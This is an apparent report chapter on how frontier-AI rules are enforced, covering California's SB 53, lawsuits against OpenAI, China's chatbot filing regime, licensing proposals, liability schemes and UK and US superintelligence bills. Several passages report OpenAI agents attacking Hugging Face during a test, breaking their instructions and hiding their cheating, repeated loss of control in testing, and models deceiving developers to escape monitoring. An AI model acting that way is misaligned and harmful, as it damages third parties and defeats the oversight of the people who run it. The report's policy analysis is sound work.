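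Even so, the clause would have let a court decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Under the final Act, a court can decide only whether the company followed its own framework, published and reported what it had to, and told the truth.

### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

No enforcement action under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, although a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of several breaches.

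The first accusation under California's new AI safety law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. OpenAI rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required models at that level to have special safeguards against deceiving their developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which this one could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. A prosecutor would therefore have had to prove the meaning of the framework as well as the model's capabilities.

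A later accusation is much easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. If a court disagreed and counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

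"It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune*. The dispute nevertheless shows an advantage of such rules, because an outsider with no access to OpenAI's computers could identify a possible breach by comparing two public documents. Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek fines under the law, so he would still have to decide to act.

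The year's most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is because the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The EU's definition of a serious incident has much the same gap.

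New York and Illinois adopted definitions close to California's, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Older laws have produced the lawsuits

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in August, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. He sued the company on 16 November. On its first page, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two laws that long predate frontier AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets a court stop conduct that endangers the community.

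According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power can struggle to learn what happened inside a laboratory. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

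The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could specify how the company must contain and monitor its models during tests, which no American AI statute does. But the state must first prove that its broad legal theories fit the facts, and a final judgment could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models several times.

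Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court under the same Unfair Competition Law, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They asked the court to halt further development, which is closer to a ban. Private plaintiffs must also show that the practice cost them money or property. A judge may be reluctant to stop an entire industry's research under a general statute when the legislature has chosen to require disclosure instead.

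Other states have concentrated on harm to users. Kentucky sued over the companion service Character.AI, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida's suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product and names Sam Altman personally. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children and adults before California did. These cases concern products already in use, so there are victims and a record of what the chatbot told them, evidence that rarely exists for an unreleased model.

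The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted records of incidents and safeguards. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it typically negotiates a consent order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company later violates it. Such an order could indirectly create a binding red line. If OpenAI or Anthropic agreed in one never to test certain models with internet access, it could no longer drop that limit by editing its framework.

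### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can pre-empt (override) state law by passing a federal statute, but attempts to do so for AI have met resistance. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with laws the administration considers burdensome.

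An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, as the National Law Review notes, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months later. None of the three state laws had been repealed by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared them. Bills in Congress would license frontier developers, and the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence, but the state laws remain the only American statutes aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models.

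The states have prepared for a federal law that works alongside theirs. New York can accept reports made under equivalent or stricter federal rules in place of those its own law requires. Illinois can do the same for incident reports, risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If Congress instead replaced the state rules with weaker ones, lawsuits like Bonta's might survive because they rest on laws that apply to every business, but that would depend on how Congress worded the statute.

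Companies can challenge state laws too. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued on constitutional grounds to block Colorado's AI Act and a California law on the disclosure of training data. Neither suit concerns SB 53, but if courts ruled that compulsory disclosure about AI models violates a company's freedom of speech, SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework could also be vulnerable.

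### China's check before public release

China controls the release of AI services more tightly than any American state does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these requirements cover almost any general-purpose chatbot.

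The provider tests its own model and submits the results, along with information about its training data and its lists of blocked keywords. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reviews the application and can question the model itself before passing the case to the national office. The CAC publishes the names of the services that complete the process, and 302 had done so by the end of 2024.

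Chinese law distinguishes a filing, which informs the authorities, from a permit, which they grant. For a public chatbot the difference is mostly formal, because a company cannot lawfully launch until the regulator accepts its filing. The procedure works as a licence for release but not for development, since the Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of any size, and use it to automate its own AI research, without filing anything under these rules.

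The tests concentrate on what a model tells its users. A national standards committee, known as TC260, set out the details in February 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. The list contains 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of the state
- discrimination
- commercial misconduct
- infringement of other people's rights
- inaccuracy or unreliability in sensitive services, such as medical information

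Under the 2024 requirements, a provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test its model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

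These thresholds are precise, and a regulator can check them quickly. They suit risks made up of many small failures, which a platform can catch with filters and deletions, but not self-replication or help with a biological weapon, where 100 failures in 1,000 attempts would be alarming and even one might matter. None of the 31 risks involves a model escaping human control.

The CAC does enforce the procedure. In June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, which included unregistered services, had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products. Unregistered services are fairly easy to detect because they have to be visible to attract users, and the authorities can have them removed from app stores or block them if they are foreign. A model that a company kept to itself would be harder to detect.

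China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that future AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The revised version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is guidance, and nobody can be punished merely for breaching it. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI risks, but they do not define loss of control or forbid any system that might cause it.

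The framework could still become binding. TC260's content requirements also began as a technical document, and they now determine in practice what a company must show before launch. If the committee wrote tests for replication or resistance to shutdown and the CAC added them to the filing procedure, the regulator could bar failing models from the Chinese market. Developers could still use those models internally unless the government also narrowed the research exemption.

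## Would licences be easier to enforce than bans?

China's filing procedure requires a company to satisfy the regulator before it launches a chatbot. A licensing regime for advanced AI would likewise require developers of dangerous models to get approval first. Such a regime would ban the activity for anyone without a licence. An authority would have to find unlicensed developers just as it would have to find people who break an outright ban, so any gain in enforceability would come from the developers who apply.

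### How a licence would work

A licensing law first has to define which models need a licence. Compute is the easiest criterion to apply before training, because a developer plans the size of a run in advance and has to reserve the chips. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. Spending is recorded in a company's accounts, and California's vetoed SB 1047 used it alongside compute, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. But the same money buys a more capable model each year, so a fixed spending threshold gradually exempts dangerous models.

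A developer above the trigger would then submit evidence to an agency, probably including test results, a plan for protecting the model's weights, and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level). The agency, or private evaluators it has approved, would check the evidence. The agency could then grant the licence, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as keeping the model off the internet during tests.

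If the developer broke a condition, the agency could suspend or revoke the licence. In Chapter 8 of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes building this power into AI chips. A chip would perform a fixed amount of computation and then need a new authorisation, so a regulator could end a licence by withholding the next authorisation.

### Approval before training or before release?

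An agency that decides whether to grant a licence just before release can test the finished model, but by then the company may have used it in its own research for months, and a thief may have copied it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check at release would have come too late.

Approval before training avoids that problem but requires the agency to judge a model that does not exist yet. The agency can inspect the developer's security and monitoring and ask for forecasts based on smaller models. These forecasts are more reliable about how well a model will predict text than about whether it will be able to design a pathogen.

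Under traditional American nuclear regulation, a utility needed a construction permit before it built a reactor and an operating licence before it ran one. An AI agency could likewise permit training under strict security, then decide separately on internal use and release once it had test results.

The second decision is harder to make freely, because the applicant has already spent the money. In January 1984 a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused an operating licence to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, citing doubts about quality control. No board had done this before. After more inspections and hearings, the board reversed its decision the same year. The extra evidence may have justified the reversal, but few agencies would find it easy to write off a project worth billions. A refusal before training costs the applicant much less.

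### The proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for licensing. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to test models before release, report incidents and submit to audits.

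*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, made the fullest early case for regulating frontier AI. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is deployed, and that models spread quickly after a leak or an open release. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and discussed licences as a strong way to enforce them. It also warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks justified.

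Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another bill, which would not require licences. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without meeting these duties would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

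This prohibition would be easy to apply because it depends only on whether a developer has supplied what the department asked for. But a developer that took part could release a model that had failed every test. The bill postpones the harder choice of a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, which the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend within 360 days. The Secretary could also propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. That makes the compute threshold hard to update, even though better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

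Aguirre's scheme of the same year goes much further. It sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer whose system was strong in two of these would have to register before training and get a safety case approved before release. A system strong in all three would also need approval before training. No system could be licensed above 10^27 FLOP of training, or 10^20 FLOP a second in operation, until states agreed internationally to raise the cap. At the efficiency typical of large runs, the training limit corresponds to about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days.

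In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among the signatories, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later. The letter does not propose a licence or ask any company to slow down, but the signatories held that competitive pressure stops any single company or country from slowing down alone. This is relevant to enforcement because a licensing agency could apply one rule to every domestic developer at once.

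Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. By November he wanted it to be able to stop training and internal use as well. The November outline would also require risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, testing by government agencies or evaluators they license, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, Parekh (2026) compares the embedded evaluators to bank examiners and describes the whole proposal as close to a "license to train".

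Under a licence, a developer must wait for the agency's approval. If the agency has only a power to block, the developer may proceed unless the agency objects in time, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. Amodei's outline does not specify which rule would apply, so a bill would have to specify it.

The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An inspector could check this largely from records of when training finished and when researchers first used the model. Someone would have to decide whether the model was "significantly" more capable than the last one, though not whether it was safe. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

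Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, and found that it delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the idea but considers the period too short. He would also rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland's limit would be easier to enforce, because an auditor can count chip-hours but must judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

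| Proposal | Trigger | What would need approval | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | Capability | AI work above the threshold | Not law; Altman later opposed approval before release |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Development of covered models | Not law |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Potentially dangerous capabilities | Release, and possibly development | A research proposal |
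| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Nothing, but testing is compulsory | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Aguirre's tiers (2025) | Autonomy, generality, intelligence and compute | Release, and training of the strongest systems | A proposal in an essay |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | None | Nothing | A request with no legal force |
| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Frontier models and capability thresholds | The state could block training, internal use or release | An outline, not yet a bill |

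The Senate referred the Risk Evaluation Act to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill has not advanced since, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It lapses when the current Congress ends. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but President Trump could veto it. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence, also contains an approval requirement.

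### What drug and nuclear licensing suggest

The main argument for licensing is that it shifts the burden of proof to developers. To enforce a ban on dangerous models, an authority must show that a particular model is dangerous, but to enforce a licensing rule it only has to show that the developer has no licence. Stuart Russell stated the principle at an international meeting of AI scientists, saying that if developers cannot demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop" (Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

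Drug regulation in the United States works this way. Before first testing a new drug on people, a company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. Before selling the drug, the company must supply substantial evidence that it works and adequate evidence that it is safe. If that evidence is lacking, the FDA can refuse approval without going to court. The company can appeal, but the drug stays off the market during the appeal.

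The US government did something similar with AI models in 2026, without a licensing law. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided the model had similar capabilities. Both companies complied without a trial. But the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so a developer could not have known in advance what evidence would satisfy it. A licensing law would have to include published criteria, which again raises the problem of defining them.

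Withdrawing permission is slower than refusing it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that a later trial confirmed its benefit. The trial failed to do so in 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the approval ended only in April 2023. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time. Short licence terms would reduce the problem. If a licence expired every six months, the developer would have to make its case again each time, and the agency could stop a model by declining to renew.

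Drugs and reactors are also easier to judge in advance than AI models. A clinical trial can measure a drug's effects in thousands of patients, and the drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial, as an AI model might in a test. Reviews of drugs and reactors can also take longer than the few months between new models from leading AI companies. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and the NRC took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

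Even a strict licensing authority can miss a breach by a company it knows well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. In late 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The licence gave the NRC access to the site and the authority to close it, but the NRC still had to recognise the danger and be willing to order a shutdown.

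### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Critics object that big companies want licences to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). In September he had described fears about AI as a panic and argued that developers were responsible for the safety of their own technology (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business has no need to capture these rules because it created them. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

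The economist George Stigler made a general form of this objection in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, often by using it to limit entry. A licence that cost $50 million in tests, security and paperwork would use up 0.25% of a year's revenue for the example company, which has a turnover of $20 billion, but half of a year's revenue for a start-up with revenue of $100 million.

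Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for either of the last two.

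Legislators can reduce the danger by exempting small developers, as the state laws do, and by writing the criteria themselves. The objection is weaker as an argument for having no licences, because Sacks's alternative leaves safety to the same companies and gives them more discretion than any licence would.

Regulatory capture can also happen after a law passes. An AI agency would need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies applying for licences or might hope to. If fees funded the agency, it would also depend on those companies for money. Drug companies' fees, for example, pay for a large share of the FDA's drug reviews. Conflict-of-interest rules, which the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework included, help with the staffing problem, and paying for the agency from general taxation would reduce its dependence on fees.

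### Could an agency judge the evidence?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a regulatory proposal by OpenAI, finds that most of what the regime would need to work does not exist yet. OpenAI described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it did the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Amodei's outline depends on similar institutions.

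Supporters can answer that the government already has some of the capacity it would need. The Department of Energy runs laboratories with supercomputers and experts on nuclear weapons, which is presumably one reason Blumenthal and Hawley chose it, although their bill provides no new money. Licensed private evaluators could add capacity. Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, an agency would also review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with procedural and judicial safeguards against excessive discretion.

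More staff would not remove the scientific uncertainty. Lifland expects contested judgements whenever a government blocks a model, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. He still prefers that the government make them, since companies would otherwise weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Under a licence, the developer at least has to wait when the evidence is inconclusive. That helps only if the agency is willing to refuse a valuable model on such evidence, and the delay at Davis-Besse suggests that it may not be.

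### Models that a licence could miss

The Risk Evaluation Act's prohibition on deployment would not cover internal use. A company would become a covered developer as soon as it took steps to start a training run, so the Department of Energy could demand information early. The company could be fined for breaking its duties. But the Act defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model for its own research without breaching the prohibition, however dangerous the model was. Amodei's plan would cover internal use, but an agency would still need evaluators or reliable records inside the company to know when that use had begun.

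Downloadable models pose the opposite problem. The Act counts an open-source release as deployment, so the developer would have to enter the testing programme first. Revoking permission after the release would achieve little, because copies would be on computers around the world. A licensing agency would therefore have to treat the decision as final and ask for stronger evidence than it would for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A strict safety standard could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable weights without mentioning open models, although Anthropic has said that it never advocated such a ban.

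A country or a bloc such as the EU can bar unlicensed foreign developers from selling to its residents. It cannot easily stop those residents from downloading a foreign model, and it cannot order a developer abroad to stop training. Licences are no better than bans on either point, and in one respect they are harder to enforce. Under a ban on training models above 10^27 FLOP, any training run above that limit is a breach, but under a licensing system an inspector who finds such a run must also establish whose it is and whether it stays within the terms of a licence.

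### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under a liability rule, a developer could train and release models without prior approval but would have to pay for the harm they caused. The rule applies equally to models used internally and to downloadable ones, and victims can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. But it deters poorly when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns, as the example of the underfunded electric utility shows.

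Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable too. Amodei prefers liability based on fault, in addition to regulation. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Shavell's comparison of strict liability and negligence gives some support to Amodei's choice. But to find fault, a court needs to know what proper care looks like, and licence conditions could set that out.

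Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests collecting part of the cost of a catastrophe in advance. If a smaller accident shows that a developer also risked a disaster too large to compensate, a court would add punitive damages. Suppose a course of conduct has a probability c of causing a catastrophe with harm H, and a probability a of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The extra damages D make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe if

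a × D = c × H, so D = c × H / a.

A one in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $100 million. If a smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening, a court would divide the expected cost by 1% and add $10 billion to the damages for that accident, which a company with $40 billion in assets could pay. An accident like the intrusion at Hugging Face might justify such an award. But the court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and two reasonable experts could differ by a factor of a hundred. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

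Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect developers before anything goes wrong. An insurer could charge less for good containment or refuse to cover a reckless company, which then couldn't lawfully operate. The policy would in effect be a private licence. Checking that a developer has a valid policy is simple, but the risk would be hard to price because insurers base premiums on past losses and there have been no AI catastrophes.

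In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover unlimited losses from US nuclear accidents, so the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limited reactor operators' liability. Operators must carry private insurance, now $500 million for each large plant, and they share the cost of a worse accident through an industry pool of roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at about that total. They still need a licence from the NRC. For AI, legislators would have to choose a similar cap and decide who pays for losses above it. If they set no cap and required full cover for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, probably no insurer would offer it, and the requirement would work as a ban.

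## How would a national ban on superintelligence be enforced?

In September 2026, British and American legislators introduced bills that would ban superintelligence and make building it punishable by prison. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September.

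Neither bill is close to becoming law, but each turns the demand in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement into rules a court could apply.

### What the British bill would forbid

The clauses described here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The version that reached Parliament has the same main parts and almost the same definition of superintelligence, judging by *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, but other details may have changed.

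The definition of superintelligence covers any AI system, regardless of how intelligent it is, that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime.

A developer cannot be sure in advance what a training run will produce, so the bill also covers three kinds of "precursor".

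| Precursor | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | Suppliers must record and report who uses it |
| Skills | Breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Banned |

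The Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers of computing power. Each would keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power they used and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

For the four skills, the Home Secretary would prescribe precautions such as filtering the training data and not rewarding a model for using the skills. The skills count only if the system can exercise them without meaningful human direction. Precautions would also have to cover harmless abilities that might carry over into a dangerous one. This will be difficult for hacking, because learning to write secure software involves learning a good deal about how to break it. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why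 the precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

The draft would make automated AI research a crime, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence. The ban applies when AI systems do a substantial part of the research and determine or materially influence its aims, designs or methods, without a person having specified or approved these before each material stage. A company therefore could not approve a whole research programme once and leave the rest to its models.

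But it could pay someone to approve every stage without understanding the work. The draft's definition of the four skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such wording. A judge might treat the phrase as implied there, though criminal courts tend to resolve real doubts about a law's meaning in the defendant's favour. Repeating the phrase in the definition of automated research would close most of this loophole.

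The prohibitions also bind the Crown, which includes government departments, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems exclusively for military use.

### Stopping a project before it finishes

The Home Secretary could order a challenge inspection of any company with monitoring duties under the bill, or of anyone reasonably suspected of developing superintelligence or automating AI research. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records, and demand access to AI systems and the technical help needed to test them. They could also forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, which would make it harder for a developer to train its next model to pass.

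The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop if he or she reasonably believed that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction would not require a breach, only that one of the four skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, and that the order was necessary to reduce that risk.

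These orders could take effect long before a trial, and they require only a reasonable belief, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. They are therefore the part of the bill most likely to stop a dangerous project in time, but an innocent laboratory could also lose months of work. An emergency direction lasts at most six months unless the Home Secretary renews it and gives Parliament reasons. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice and creates no right of appeal, so a company would have to challenge one through judicial review. Defying either order carries up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

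Sobel has separately argued for an amendment on emergency powers over AI. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI believes this could become the first legal definition of the term. Sobel told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that the country was not prepared for it.

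### A ban, a pause and a licence

The American bill has a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI, and a licensing system to follow the pause. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce all three, with advice from a board of experts.

*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 per chip per hour. Many more companies can afford that than have trained a leading model.

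Stan reports that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, for example, and it opened a year later but had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. The condition also gives the administration a lot of control over the result, because a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

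Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These rules would work like the licences proposed since 2023, and the department would have the same difficulty judging a model that does not exist yet.

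Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign the department should watch for, which is much milder than a ban. The difference matters most for deception, because a literal ban on systems able to deceive humans would probably cover every leading model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, although they had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

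### Do the definitions cover existing models?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also includes any system that someone could easily modify to do so.

On a plain reading, that wording already covers the best models of late 2026. They match or beat skilled people at much of programming, mathematics and written analysis, which is a broad range by ordinary standards. Axios reported that OpenAI's president said GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on the day of the announcement, could qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, so a prosecutor could use the remark as evidence.

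The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem. According to Stan's account, the bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, and the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also uses "exceeds". A system that only matches human performance would no longer meet the definition, and "most" is a stricter test than "a broad range".

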